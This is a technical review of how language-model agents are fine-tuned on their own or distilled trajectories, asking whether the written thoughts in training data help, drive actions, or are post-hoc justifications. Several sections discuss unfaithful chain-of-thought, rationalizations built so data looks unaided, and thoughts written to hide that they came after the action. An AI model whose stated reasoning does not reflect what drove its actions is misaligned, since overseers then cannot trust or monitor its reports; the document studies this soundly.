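# The Role of Written Thoughts in Training Agents on Their Own Trajectories

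## Background: agents trained on their own thoughts and actions

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing one action after another. The task might be to answer a question by searching the web, repair a piece of software or find an object in a simulated house. After each action, the environment returns an observation, such as a web page or an error message. The program adds the observation to the model's context, the text the model receives as input, and the model chooses again. Many agents also write a short passage of reasoning, usually called a thought, before they act. Thoughts have no effect on the environment. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with its observations, thoughts and actions in order.

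To train on trajectories, developers run an agent on many tasks, keep the runs that succeeded, and fine-tune a model on them, adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to produce the same text. The training data includes the thoughts as well as the actions, but developers have checked only that the runs succeeded. It remains open whether the thoughts make the trained agent better, whether the agent acts on them or they only look like the reasons for its actions, and whether people can still read them after several rounds of training.

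### A household task in the ReAct format

The standard layout for such trajectories comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At each step, the agent has a context containing everything it has observed and done so far, and a policy that assigns a probability to each possible action given that context. *ReAct* expands the set of possible actions to include any string of language, which it calls a thought. A thought returns no observation and only adds to the context, where later thoughts and actions can draw on it.

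One of their test beds was ALFWorld, a text game that simulates a household. A single task can involve more than 50 locations and take an expert player more than 50 steps. The run below is invented and far shorter, but it follows the format. Its task is to examine a sheet of paper under a desk lamp.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need a sheet of paper and then a desk lamp. Paper often lies on tables. | go to coffeetable 1 | Coffeetable 1 holds paper 2 and a remote control. |
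| 2 | Paper 2 is here, so I should take it. | take paper 2 | You pick up paper 2. |
| 3 | I have the paper. Next I need a desk lamp, which is probably on a desk. | go to desk 1 | Desk 1 holds desklamp 1 and a pencil. |
| 4 | The lamp is here and I am holding the paper. | use desklamp 1 | The lamp is on. Task complete. |

The thoughts in the table break the goal into parts, keep track of which parts are done, and supply common sense about where household objects usually are. Yao and colleagues included thoughts in their ALFWorld examples for the same purposes. They put a thought before every action for question answering, but in ALFWorld, where many actions are routine, they let the model decide when to write one. A real ALFWorld trajectory therefore mixes reasoned actions, which follow a written thought, with direct actions, which do not.

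### The self-training loop

The practice of training a model on its own successful reasoning is slightly older than ReAct. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (the "Self-Taught Reasoner"), applied it to single questions. Their starting point was that large collections of questions with answers exist, while large collections of good written reasoning mostly do not. The loop runs as follows:

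1. Show the model a handful of worked examples, and have it write a rationale and then an answer for every question in the training set.
2. Keep the rationales whose answer matches the reference answer, and discard the others.
3. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on what remains.
4. Use the fine-tuned model to write the next batch of rationales, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

A question the model never gets right contributes nothing to this loop. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step they call rationalization. They gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write a rationale leading to that answer, and deleted the hint, so the training example looked as if the model had reasoned to the answer without help.

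They tested the method on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a five-way multiple-choice test, GPT-J reached 60.0% when trained to answer directly, 68.8% with the basic loop and 72.5% with rationalization. On a set of grade-school word problems, the figures were 5.8%, 10.1% and 10.7%. GPT-J wrote all the rationales it trained on. For the final CommonsenseQA model, rationales written without seeing the answer covered 78.2% of the training questions, and rationales written from the hint covered another 8.5%.

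The agent version replaces the question with a task and the single answer with a sequence of actions. In *ReST meets ReAct*, Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2023) repeatedly trained a ReAct-style question-answering agent on its earlier trajectories, with feedback from an AI model. They started with a large prompted model and, after two rounds, had a fine-tuned model that performed comparably with about a hundredth of the parameters. *Re-ReST* (2024) samples several attempts per task, trains on the good ones, and uses a second model to repair failed attempts using feedback from the environment. The approach is still in use. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026) describes a supervised stage before reinforcement learning that generates trajectories in bulk, selects among them by reward, and trains on interleaved thoughts, actions and observations.

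Some work that resembles this loop is distillation, in which a student model trains on trajectories from a different and usually stronger teacher. In *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned smaller models on successful trajectories that GPT-4 had written, with each thought preceding its action. Yao and colleagues likewise trained smaller models on 3,000 correctly answered trajectories from a larger one, and the format with thoughts performed best. These results may not carry over to models trained on their own trajectories. A teacher's thoughts may help a student because they contain knowledge the student lacks, and a model's own thoughts cannot help it in that way.

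Success is also a much less precise signal when an agent takes many actions instead of giving one answer. STaR checks the single answer that a rationale leads to, whereas the four actions in the desk-lamp task are judged together at the end. An agent can wander through three empty rooms and still succeed, or do nearly everything right and fail because of one command. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a manual analysis of 20 trajectories, which found that even in failed software-repair runs at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. Discarding failed runs therefore discards many sound steps, and keeping successful runs probably keeps some bad ones. MiniMax calls outcome-based rewards insufficient for assigning credit in trajectories that can contain thousands of actions.

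### The loss for one step

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given text token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), a report on a family of research agents, writes the objective for an agent as the log-probability of the thought and the action together, given the task and the history. Let c stand for the context at one step, h for the thought and a for the action. The chain rule of probability splits the loss for that step into two terms:

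−log p(h, a | c) = −log p(h | c) − log p(a | c, h)

The thought term, −log p(h | c), falls as the model becomes more likely to write the recorded thought in that situation. The action term, −log p(a | c, h), falls as the model becomes more likely to take the recorded action once the thought is in its context. At step 3 of the household run, the thought term trains the model to write that the lamp is probably on a desk, and the action term trains it to go to desk 1. Observations usually add nothing to the loss because the environment produced them.

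Each term is itself a sum over tokens, and thoughts tend to be longer than actions. If a thought has 20 tokens and its action has 5, four fifths of the summands concern the thought. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents*, argue that the plentiful reasoning tokens can drown out the rare but decisive action tokens. Their method, which uses thoughts from a teacher model, computes a separate loss for each kind of token and gives each its own weight. Other researchers drop one of the terms altogether. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, apply the likelihood loss to action tokens only and add a penalty that keeps the model's thinking close to that of the original model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, do the reverse on a random share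 of their examples, removing the action term and training on the thought alone. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.)

The action term does not require the model to use the thought. It conditions on both the context c and the thought h, so if the context already makes the right action easy to predict, the model can lower the loss by learning to predict the action from the context alone, even though the thought still appears between them.

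### What an outcome filter leaves unchecked

An outcome filter keeps a trajectory for training only if the task succeeded. It multiplies every term in the trajectory's loss by the same number R, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. R depends on what happened in the environment, and a thought does not act on the environment. So two trajectories with identical actions and observations receive the same R, even if one contains careful reasoning and the other contains nonsense.

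The filter does favour some thoughts indirectly. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a thought among the retained runs is

p(h | c, success) = p(h | c) × p(success | c, h) / p(success | c)

Suppose that at step 3 the agent writes "probably on a desk" in half its runs and "probably on a shelf" in the other half, and that 60% of the desk runs succeed but only 30% of the shelf runs do. The desk thought then appears in two thirds of the retained runs, and training makes it more common. But if the agent would walk to desk 1 after either thought, both groups succeed equally often and the filter leaves their proportions unchanged. The filter selects thoughts for their usefulness to the agent's later behaviour, so it can keep a false thought that leads to the right action, or a thought that has no effect on the agent's actions.

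The same holds for reinforcement learning (RL) when the reward depends only on the outcome. RL makes outputs more or less likely according to their reward. Zelikman and colleagues show that their loop approximates a standard RL update, in which the reward multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of the rationale and answer together, so a correct answer reinforces every word of the rationale. Developers can change this by rewarding the text itself. MiniMax, for example, rewards well-structured intermediate reasoning and penalises mixing languages.

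Keeping only trajectories with correct final answers does not ensure that their reasoning is sound, though some developers claim it does. *WebResearcher* (2025) retains only trajectories whose final answer exactly matches the reference, and concludes that the resulting data contains "both correct reasoning processes and accurate conclusions". The filter supports only the claim about conclusions. When Yao and colleagues read 50 correct ReAct trajectories on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, they found invented reasoning or facts in 6% of them. For reasoning without any search actions, the figure was 14%. These are small samples from one prompted model, and the rate surely varies with the task. Zelikman and colleagues point out that guessing alone gives a correct answer about 20% of the time on CommonsenseQA. They also found that sampling more randomly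 to collect more successes produced more correct answers with faulty reasoning, and that in arithmetic the written working then gradually became meaningless.

### Three jobs a thought could do

If an agent trained with thoughts does better than one trained without them, the thoughts might have served as a training signal, as computation or as memory. Distinguishing these roles requires different experiments.

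Thoughts in the training data shape the agent's weights. Learning to write that desk lamps are usually on desks could strengthen an association that the agent then uses even when it writes no thoughts. A researcher can test for this by training two copies of a model on the same trajectories, one with the thoughts and one with the thoughts deleted, and having both act directly, without writing thoughts, at run time. If the copy trained with thoughts still performs better, the benefit is in its weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues use a related design within a single training run. At successive checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, they force a direct action by starting the model's response with the tag that opens an action, and compare it with the action the model takes after writing a thought. Better direct actions at later checkpoints would show that training had produced gains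 that need no thought at run time, but the actions in the data could have caused those gains. Researchers would need a copy trained without thoughts to tell whether the thoughts contributed.

A thought serves as computation that improves the next action. A model does a roughly fixed amount of work per token, so writing before acting gives it more steps to work something out. To test this, researchers keep the weights fixed and compare the actions one trained model takes in the same context with and without a thought. Worse actions without the thought suggest that it helped, but a model that has always written before acting may do badly simply because the format is unfamiliar. Swapping in a different thought is a cleaner test of whether the content matters. Liu, Wang and colleagues replace the model's thought with one that supports a different action, and record whether the model follows the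 substitute or keeps to the action it would have chosen from the prompt alone.

A thought that serves as memory helps the agent at a later step. "I have the paper" is of little use at step 3, where the observation just above it contains the same fact, but a similar note could matter forty steps later. An experimenter can test this by letting the agent think before every action while deleting its older thoughts from the context, or by editing an old thought and watching what the agent does afterwards. Yao and colleagues did the second with a failing ALFWorld run. They removed a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent changed course and finished the task. This single run, with human help, shows that later behaviour can depend on the thoughts, but not how often it does.

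The most common comparisons do not separate these jobs. Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B, a large model, without training it, and it reached 71% on ALFWorld with thoughts and 45% without, taking the best of six prompts in each case. Because no weights changed, the gap cannot come from a training signal, but it could come from computation, memory or both. STaR's advantage over direct answers is ambiguous in a different way. Memory for later steps hardly matters when the task is a single question, but one model was trained on rationales and also wrote them when answering, while the other did neither, so the result cannot separate training signal from computation.

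### Faithful, post-hoc and legible thoughts

A thought is faithful if it reports what determined the action, so that changing the relevant content would change the action. It is post-hoc if it justifies an action that was already fixed. It is legible if a human reader can follow it, whether or not it is faithful. A thought can be any of these and still be false. For example, if an agent writes that the lamp is in the cupboard and goes there for that reason, the thought is faithful even if the lamp is elsewhere.

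An action can be fixed before its thought is written, either in the data pipeline or inside the model. The pipeline fixes it in STaR's rationalization and in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), where Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote thoughts for actions that a person had already taken. Zelikman and colleagues note that a model could also implicitly settle on an answer at once and then write a rationale to justify it, and that a reader could not tell this from the text. Either can happen without the other. A student trained on post-hoc thoughts writes its own thoughts before acting and may well come to depend on them, while an agent trained only on thoughts that came before the action may have made its choice before writing the first word.

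STaR contains an example of a thought that is legible but unfaithful. The question describes a man who bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France, and asks where he might have been. The model's rationale explains that people wait for flights at an airport, then concludes that the answer is the train station. The example comes from experiments that included hints during training, and the model had apparently learned to copy the hinted answer regardless of what it had just written. The filter would keep this example because "train station" is the reference answer.

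Conversely, a thought can be faithful even if few readers could understand it without a key. For example, the agent in the household task might write "pap2 ok; dl>dk1" at step 3 and go to desk 1. If an experimenter changes "dk1" to "sh1" and the agent goes to shelf 1 instead, the shorthand is faithful in the sense that matters here.

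## Where the thoughts in the training data come from

A trajectory in ReAct format looks the same whether the agent wrote each thought before acting or another model added it afterwards. Developers produce the thoughts in four main ways, which differ in who writes the thought, whether the writer is given the action, and what the developers check before training.

| Procedure | Who writes the thought | What the developers check |
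|---|---|---|
| Recording | The agent, before it acts | The outcome or quality of the run |
| Explaining | A model with the action in its prompt | Usually only the actions |
| Matching | A model that must then propose an action itself | Whether the proposed action equals a known one |
| Rewriting | A model that edits an existing thought | Sometimes whether the new text fits its surroundings |

### Recording the agent's own thoughts

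The simplest procedure is to let the agent think and act, then choose which runs to keep. Aksitov and colleagues used recorded runs because their question-answering agent consults outside sources partway through, and gradients cannot pass through that step. The AI model that supplies feedback in their method could in principle mark down a thought for being wrong, which a check on success cannot do, but it may also favour thoughts that merely read well. The process started from a large prompted model and ended with a small one, so the small model's success is also partly due to distillation.

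In *UI-TARS*, Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe a more selective version for a model that operates computers and phones from screenshots. They ran the current model on hundreds of virtual PCs. Rules removed traces with obvious faults, such as repeated actions that changed nothing on the screen, and a vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text) scored the rest. Human reviewers inspected some of the remaining traces, found the step where an error occurred, and kept only the steps before it. The next version of the model was trained on what was left. This review can keep sound early steps from a run that later went wrong, whereas an outcome filter would discard the whole run.

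Recorded thoughts also preserve the agent's bad habits. In *WebClipper*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi-DeepResearch, a web research agent with 30 billion parameters, four times on each of several thousand questions. They kept the questions it answered correctly once or twice and trained the agent further on its own trajectories. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 74.6% on one benchmark of difficult searches and from 41.0% to 46.7% on another, but barely changed on two more. The retrained agent also made more tool calls on three of the four benchmarks, though the increase was negligible on one of them. On another, the average rose from 14.3 to 17.1 per question. A run that takes unnecessary steps before finding the answer still passes the filter, so the agent is trained on those steps too.

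### Explaining an action that is already known

Many recordings of people using computers contain screenshots, clicks and keystrokes but no thoughts. To turn them into ReAct-style traces, a developer can show a model each action and ask for the reason. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ReAct Meets ActRe*, call a model prompted this way ActRe because the reason comes after the action, the reverse of ReAct's order. The developer then moves the reason in front of the action, so the layout no longer shows which came first.

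The prompt in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* goes further by removing signs in the text that the thoughts were added later. Two annotators recorded 312 trajectories in a day. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the task, the earlier actions and the thoughts it had written for them, the current screenshot, and the action the person took. Red marks on the screenshot showed where the person had clicked. Claude had to write in the first person as if deciding in real time, avoid hindsight, and never mention the red marks. These instructions are sensible, since the trained agent will see no red marks when it runs, but they also make it very hard to tell from the wording that a thought was written after the action.

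Training on the 312 explained trajectories raised a 72-billion-parameter model's success rate from 14.9% to 17.2% on a benchmark of 141 Windows tasks, a gain of about three tasks. The researchers then had Claude look at each recorded screen and propose nine more thoughts and actions of its own. Adding these raised the score to 36.0%. Claude wrote the new thoughts before their actions, but the new data also provided ten times as many examples, and many of the actions were now Claude's instead of a person's. The experiment did not test these changes separately, so it doesn't show whether writing thoughts in advance contributed to the gain. Claude wrote every thought in both datasets, so the thoughts were distilled from Claude in both cases.

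An explainer can also be given information that the agent could not have had when it acted. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube software tutorials. One model located the clicks and typing in each video, and another identified details such as the click coordinates or the typed text. GPT-5 then wrote a short "inner monologue" for each step, stating the intent, the local plan and the expected change on the screen. Its prompt included the screen before and after the action, and a transcript of speech from one minute before to one minute after it.

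GPT-5 could therefore describe a change as expected when it had already seen it. If clicking an unlabelled icon opens a window for choosing a file format, GPT-5 can predict that window in the monologue, and the trained agent must learn to write the same prediction from the icon alone. This might teach the agent what the icon does, or it might teach it to make confident guesses. The transcript does help, though, because when a narrator says "we need the totals, so I'll add a column", GPT-5 can use that reason instead of inventing one. Training on the video data before ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on individual steps from 64.1% to 69.3% on a test of desktop and web tasks. The video data included both actions and monologues, so this result doesn't show how much the monologues contributed.

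### A3T and reasons for random actions

In the examples so far, a person had some reason for each action, even if nobody recorded it. A3T, the training framework that Yang and colleagues built around ActRe, asks for reasons for actions that a program picked at random. The aim is to find solutions that the agent would not reach by following its own thoughts. It works as follows:

1. Prompt GPT-3.5 to produce ReAct-style trajectories, keep the successful ones, and fine-tune Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on them. This is round 0, and it is distillation.
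2. Run the fine-tuned agent on the training tasks and collect the tasks it fails.
3. Run each failed task again, up to 40 times in ALFWorld and up to 20 times in WebShop, a simulated online shop. At each step, with probability 0.5, replace the agent's choice with a randomly sampled action. Ask GPT-3.5 for a reason and place it in front of the action. At the other steps, the agent writes its own thought and acts after it.
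4. Keep the new runs that succeed and discard those that fail. Keep the agent's original failure as a negative example.
5. Fine-tune on all the trajectories collected so far, and repeat from step 2 until three such rounds are complete.

In one WebShop task, the agent on its own bought the first item on the results page and earned two thirds of the full reward. In a composed run, it opened the same item, but a randomly sampled action then took it back to the results, and GPT-3.5 explained the action as looking for other options. The agent then went to the second page and bought an item that matched the request exactly. Going back was a good move and the explanation is a fair defence of it, but the action was chosen at random.

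The worked examples in the ActRe prompt also show that a reason can be too general to single out its action. In the WebShop example, the shopper selects a scent, selects a size and presses the buy button. The prompt uses the same sentence to explain all three clicks, which is that the item has the right scent and size and seems good to buy. An agent that reads this sentence still has to use the rest of its context to work out which click comes next.

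#### The contrastive objective

Suppose the data for one task contain K successful trajectories s₁, …, s_K and one failure f. Yang and colleagues give each success a reward of 1 and the failure a reward of −1. Writing ∇ log p for the direction that makes a trajectory more likely, the update is

Σ ∇ log p(s_k) − ∇ log p(f)

which they rearrange as

(1 − 1/K) Σ ∇ log p(s_k) + (1/K) Σ [∇ log p(s_k) − ∇ log p(f)]

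The first part is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the successes. The second raises the probability of each success relative to the failure. With four successes, the first part has a weight of 3/4 and the second 1/4. With one success, only the second part remains, which Yang and colleagues expect to make training unstable. Random exploration helps by supplying several successes per task.

Here p covers the whole trajectory, including the thoughts and, unusually, the observations, so the penalty applies to every thought in a failed run, even the sound ones. The contrast could also push the agent towards GPT-3.5's writing style as well as towards better actions. On tasks the agent had failed, GPT-3.5 wrote roughly half the thoughts in the successful composed runs, while Mistral wrote all the thoughts in the failed runs. This effect may be small, since failed runs made up about 4% of the ALFWorld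 training data and 10% to 13% of the WebShop data.

#### Results over four rounds

The table gives success rates in percent on 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks and 500 WebShop test tasks. Under "Any agent so far", a task counts as solved if the agent from that round or any earlier round solved it.

| Round | ALFWorld, one attempt | ALFWorld, any agent so far | WebShop, one attempt | WebShop, any agent so far |
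|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 86 | 45.4 | 45.4 |
| 1 | 94 | 97 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| 2 | 96 | 99 | 48.0 | 53.4 |
| 3 | 95 | 100 | 49.0 | 54.8 |

The 100% in the paper's abstract comes from the "any agent" column, so reaching it takes up to four attempts by four different agents. The best single agent solved 96%, which an earlier agent trained without thoughts had already reached. Most of the improvement in single attempts came in round 1, and the later ALFWorld scores differ by no more than three tasks. Progress was steadier on a second set of 140 ALFWorld tasks that are closer to the training tasks, with scores of 80%, 87%, 91% and 93%. On WebShop, the average person succeeds 50.0% of the time and experts 59.6%.

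It is hard to say how much the reasons contributed to this, because the paper's ablation experiments vary the rewards and the training objective but none removes the reasons. On WebShop, imitating the explored actions and their reasons seems to have done little by itself. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on round 1's successful trajectories gave a success rate of 45.6%, against 45.4% in round 0. Penalising failures brought it to 49.0%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for which only supervised fine-tuning was available, fell from 48.0% to 46.8% after a round of new data.

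### Sampling until the action matches

Qin and colleagues first used ActRe on human action traces, but then objected that a writer who knows the action in advance tends to bend the thought to fit it. The resulting thought may match the action superficially but omit the reasons someone would have had for choosing it. Their prompt also steered the explainer towards five patterns, including breaking a task into parts, recognising milestones and reflecting on errors, so some of the apparent deliberation in these thoughts comes from the prompt.

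Their remedy, thought bootstrapping, hides the action from the writer:

1. Take the context from a human trace up to some step, without the action that the person took next.
2. Have an early checkpoint of UI-TARS write a thought and then an action. Do this several times, up to a fixed limit.
3. Keep a thought whose action equals the person's action.

STaR's basic loop does the same thing with a reference answer in place of a human action, and its rationalization step corresponds to explaining. UI-TARS also used both procedures and kept copies of the traces without thoughts.

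#### What matching and explaining sample from

Matching changes the mix of thoughts in the same way as an outcome filter, with a match at one step in place of success at the end of the run. With c for the context and h for the thought as before, and a* for the known action, the kept thoughts have probability

p(h | c, a*) = p(h | c) × p(a* | c, h) / p(a* | c)

where p(a* | c) is the sum of p(h | c) × p(a* | c, h) over all thoughts.

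When the explainer is given an action and asked for a reason, it samples thoughts from a different distribution, q(h | c, a*). The procedure does not constrain q by either factor in the formula. The explainer may write thoughts that the agent would almost never have had, or thoughts that would have led the agent to a different action. The difference remains even when the same model is both explainer and agent, because defending a given action is a different task from choosing one.

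Suppose a person carrying a sheet of paper in the household game went to desk 1 to look for a lamp. In that situation, the checkpoint could write thought A, that lamps are often on shelves, or thought B, that they are usually on desks.

| Thought | Chance of writing it | Chance of then going to desk 1 | Product | Share of kept samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (shelves) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
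| B (desks) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.77 |

The products add up to 0.31, so 31% of samples match and each kept sample takes about 3.2 tries. Dividing each product by 0.31 gives the last column. Matching has made the less common thought dominant, as Qin and colleagues wanted, but 23% of the kept samples still pair a thought about shelves with a walk to the desk.

Now suppose the checkpoint ignores its thoughts and goes to desk 1 with probability 0.31 after either one. The products are 0.217 and 0.093, which again add up to 0.31. Each kept sample still takes about 3.2 tries, but the shares remain 0.7 and 0.3, as they were before matching. Most of the training examples therefore show an agent that mentions shelves and walks to a desk. A developer who looked only at the match rate would see no difference between the two cases.

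The second case shows that bootstrapping cannot ensure that the reasoning "aligns causally with the chosen action", although Qin and colleagues write that it does. Matching favours thoughts that affect the action only to the extent that the checkpoint's actions already depend on its thoughts. The procedure does not measure that dependence, so developers would have to measure it separately by swapping in different thoughts. When the checkpoint does use its thoughts, matching is probably the better starting point, because explaining has no similar tendency to favour thoughts that produce the action.

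#### The cost of hiding the action

Matching works best on steps the checkpoint can already get right. On steps where the checkpoint takes the person's action only 1% of the time, ten tries per step will produce a match for fewer than one step in ten. The model may have the most to learn from these steps. Explaining produces a thought for any step, however unlikely the action, which is a good practical reason to keep it.

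Matching one step at a time takes far fewer samples than waiting for the agent to reproduce an entire human run, because the developer returns to the person's context after each step, whatever the checkpoint proposed. If each of ten steps has a 0.31 chance of a match, matching them all takes about 32 samples on average, while reproducing all ten actions in one run would take about 120,000 attempts. An agent rarely has to copy every action to succeed, so this comparison overstates the difficulty of passing an ordinary outcome filter, but it explains why developers who already have human demonstrations work one step at a time.

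### Rewriting thoughts that already exist

Developers also rewrite thoughts after a run, either to change the style or to repair trajectories after removing steps. The two published examples here give different impressions of how much the wording matters.

In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted web research agents to search more before answering. For each run, a program generated a random plan of three to eight tool calls. The first call was a search, and each later call was equally likely to be another search or opening a web page. Qwen3-32B, a larger model than the ones they trained, carried out the plan. The program began each thought with a cue, such as a suggestion to examine one of the pages found, and Qwen3-32B wrote the rest of the thought and then acted. Zeng and colleagues kept the runs with correct answers and valid formatting, and had Claude paraphrase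 the thoughts into shorter, more natural language.

Like A3T, this pipeline picks the kind of action at random before any thought exists. But the cue is in the context when the model acts, so it can influence the action. With the plan in the prompt and no cues, Qwen3-32B followed the plan 28% of the time. Adding cues raised this to 77% and increased the average number of tool calls from 2.1 to 4.4. This is good evidence that the opening words of a thought can change what that model does next. However, Claude later paraphrased the wording that produced the action, so the training data contains different wording.

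Leaving out the paraphrase made little difference. The table shows scores for an 8-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

| Training data | Multi-step questions | GPQA | WebWalkerQA | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 0.650 | 0.475 | 0.474 | 0.510 |
| Without Claude's rewriting | 0.648 | 0.471 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Without cues | 0.609 | 0.511 | 0.411 | 0.472 |

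Removing the cues lowered three of the four scores and raised the one on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The cues changed which tools Qwen3-32B used, so the lower scores may come from less varied actions in the data rather than from the missing text. Reinforcement learning may also have reduced differences in wording that were larger just after fine-tuning.

*WebClipper* rewrites thoughts that refer to steps it has deleted from a trajectory. It first turns the trajectory into a graph that links each action to the information it used and produced, then deletes the steps that the final answer did not need. In one example, an agent searches for the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics, opens a page about the 2019 prize by mistake, and then writes that the previous page was about the wrong year. Deleting the mistaken visit but keeping the thought would train the agent to report a mistake that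 is not in the trajectory. In the rewritten thought, the agent notes that the search returned relevant results and plans to open the page for 2020.

The rewriting model, Qwen3-235B, edits only the thoughts that follow a deletion. It produces three versions of each, and the developers keep the one with the lowest perplexity under the agent they are about to train. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a low value means that the agent assigns the text high probability. The thought term in the training loss is also small per token for such text, and training on it should change the agent's existing way of writing relatively little.

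A repaired thought still doesn't record why the agent acted. In the original run, the agent opened the 2020 page after seeing that the other page was wrong, but in the edited run it appears to choose correctly at once. The rewriter's instructions are somewhat in tension on this point, because they ask it to include reasoning from the failed attempts that pruning removed, but also to introduce nothing that is absent from the remaining history.

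Training on the pruned and repaired trajectories cut tool calls by about 21% on average, with accuracy close to the original agent's. Wang and colleagues then tested changes to the rewriting step. Performance fell when they took the first version instead of the one with the lowest perplexity, and it collapsed when the rewriter replaced every thought without seeing the history.

That variant both rewrote every thought and withheld the history, so it is unclear which change caused the damage. The missing history seems more likely, since Claude's paraphrases in SynPlanResearch-R1 covered every thought and did no harm. Either way, the variant changed the thoughts and not the method of choosing actions, so it is unusually direct evidence that thoughts in the training data can affect the trained agent. It shows that incoherent thoughts can do serious damage. Testing whether coherent thoughts are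 better than none requires a comparison with an agent trained on the same actions without thoughts.

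## Experiments that train agents with and without thoughts

Researchers can compare training with and without thoughts by deleting the thoughts from a copy of the trajectories and training the same model on each version. They have done this, or something close to it, for question answering, web navigation and machine-learning engineering. In each case the agent trained with thoughts did better overall, but the size of the advantage varies widely and its cause is hard to determine. A different, stronger model wrote the thoughts that each agent first learned from, so the results are better evidence about distillation than about agents that train on their own trajectories.

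### HotpotQA, with separate trajectories for each format

Yao and colleagues made an early comparison by fine-tuning the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM to answer HotpotQA questions. They generated the training data by prompting the 540-billion-parameter version, which wrote each thought before its action. Each smaller model learned one of four formats: thoughts with actions (ReAct), actions alone, reasoning without actions, or just the answer.

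When the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter models only had a few examples in their prompts, ReAct was the worst of the four formats, but after fine-tuning on 3,000 trajectories it was the best at both sizes. The 8-billion model fine-tuned on ReAct beat every prompted 62-billion model, and the 62-billion model fine-tuned on ReAct beat every prompted 540-billion one. Models that learned to look things up in Wikipedia, with or without thoughts, did much better than models that learned to answer from memory.

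The comparison between ReAct and actions alone changes more than whether the training data includes thoughts. PaLM-540B generated separate trajectories for each format, so the two training sets differ in their actions and probably in the questions they cover. Questions that a model can answer correctly without writing thoughts may well be easier on average. Both kinds of student did train for the same number of steps.

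### A web agent without its teacher's thoughts

Lù and Reddy (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*. They had Gemini 3 Pro invent 3,000 tasks on the six websites of WebArena, a benchmark whose self-hosted sites include a forum, an online shop and a code repository. Gemini then carried out the tasks, writing its thoughts before each action. It had access only to the task and the website, not to the notes it had made while inventing the task. Gemini also judged the resulting trajectories, using hints about what a successful result should look like, and 2,322 passed. Lù and Reddy fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on the 16,353 steps in these trajectories.

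They then trained three more students on the same trajectories after deleting the thoughts or cutting them short. All the students attempted 381 test tasks that people had written separately.

| Thoughts in the training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| Cut to 500 characters per block | 31.0% |
| Cut to 250 characters per block | 26.8% |
| No fine-tuning at all | 31.0% |

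Deleting the thoughts lowered the score by 7.9 percentage points, or about 30 tasks. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of this difference is about 3.5 points, so the choice of test tasks is unlikely to explain the drop. Luck in training could still account for part of it, because Lù and Reddy report only one score for each version.

In their other ablations, training on all the trajectories, including the failures, lowered the score by 4.5 points, so the thoughts seem to have mattered more than the outcome filter in this experiment. A student trained on 715 trajectories with complete thoughts scored 37.0%, higher than the student trained on 2,322 trajectories without them. That gap of 13 tasks could be noise, but it suggests that the thoughts helped at least as much as tripling the number of demonstrations.

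### Why shortened thoughts did worse than none

Both students with shortened thoughts scored below the student with no thoughts, so some thinking is not always better than none. Lù and Reddy suggest that these students learned to write reasoning that breaks off partway, and that such incoherent reasoning is worse than acting without any.

The student with 500-character thoughts solved about ten fewer tasks than the student with no thoughts, which could easily be chance. The student with 250-character thoughts solved about 26 fewer than the student with no thoughts. That difference is roughly two standard errors, so cutting thoughts to 250 characters probably does hurt performance.

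Incoherence is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. An average block of thought is about 1,000 characters long. Keeping only the beginning shortens the thought, cuts it off mid-sentence, and usually removes its conclusion. Suppose Gemini's thought describes a page of orders, compares two pending orders, and then chooses the more recent one. The first 250 characters may contain only the description. The student would then learn to describe the page and act without writing any reasoning that connects the two. This could make the student worse even if the cut fell at the end of a sentence.

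The shortness of the thoughts alone seems the least likely cause. In SynPlanResearch-R1, Claude's shorter paraphrases made almost no difference to scores after reinforcement learning. WebClipper provides some support for incoherence as a cause, since performance collapsed after a model rewrote every thought without seeing the history. But those thoughts were presumably complete sentences that did not fit their surroundings, which is a different fault from stopping in the middle.

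Training two more students would help to settle whether the problem is broken prose or the missing conclusion. One would train on complete thoughts that Gemini had written in under 250 characters. The other would train on the last 250 characters of each original thought, which start abruptly but keep the conclusion. The short complete thoughts should work well in either case, but the endings should work well only if the problem is the missing conclusion.

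### When the teacher does more of its thinking in private

Lù and Reddy also varied Gemini's thinking budget, which limits how much it reasons before responding. Their main student learned from Gemini with a reduced budget. A student that learned from Gemini with a high budget scored 24.4%, well below the untrained model.

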